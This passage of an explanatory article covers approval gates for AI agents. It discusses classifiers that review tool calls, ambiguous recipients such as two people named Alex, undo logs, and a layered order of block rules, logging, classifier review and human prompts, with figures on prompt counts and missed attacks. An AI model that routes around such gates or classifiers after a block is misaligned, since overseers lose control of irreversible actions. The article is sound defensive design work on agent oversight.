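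These checks can't necessarily determine which Alex the user meant. If the user writes "Email the draft contract to Alex Rivera" and the agent's tool call would email Northgate's Alex Rivera, the names match. If the conversation never mentions Harlan Legal, a classifier has no more evidence of a mistake than the agent had. The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies to classifiers as well as agents.

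The classifier can pass doubtful cases to a person if something reveals the doubt, such as the gate's own search for people with the same name. The gate should then ask the user immediately. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a call, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Trying another approach may be a good response to a dangerous command, but if the search finds two people named Alex, only the user can say which one they meant.

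### A layered arrangement

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies rules for blocking first, then rules for allowing, and leaves the remainder to a person. Microsoft has argued for something similar, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers. Combined with undo and a classifier, the order could be:

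1. Block what the agent may never do, such as erasing customers permanently or exceeding a limit. The approver can't override this from the prompt.
2. Run reversible actions and log each one with its exact target and an undo button.
3. Let a classifier review the rest and stop calls that don't fit the request.
4. Ask the approver about whatever is irreversible or ambiguous, with the resolved target on the prompt.

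In the running examples, the agent would archive the 200 customers without asking, and the log would list the five who paid this month at the top. For the contract email, the agent would ask the approver to choose between Harlan Legal and Northgate. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so this prompt could add that nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

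Sorting actions by reversibility may not make prompts rare. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded tasks that involved no attack, and their gate would have asked for confirmation 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A simple rule that asks before any change would have done so 1,895 times. Saving copies before some file edits removed only one prompt. Asking only about severe actions cut the total to 1,087 prompts, but that rule missed 20 of the 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action.

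A company that wants fewer prompts has to change the actions themselves, by archiving instead of deleting and by keeping a recipient list for each contract. Once the approver has picked Harlan Legal as the recipient of a draft, the gate can add the lawyer's address to that contract's list and send later drafts without asking. If the approver picks Northgate, a rival, by mistake, every later draft will go there without a prompt, so the list should expire after a few weeks and the log should keep showing the full address.
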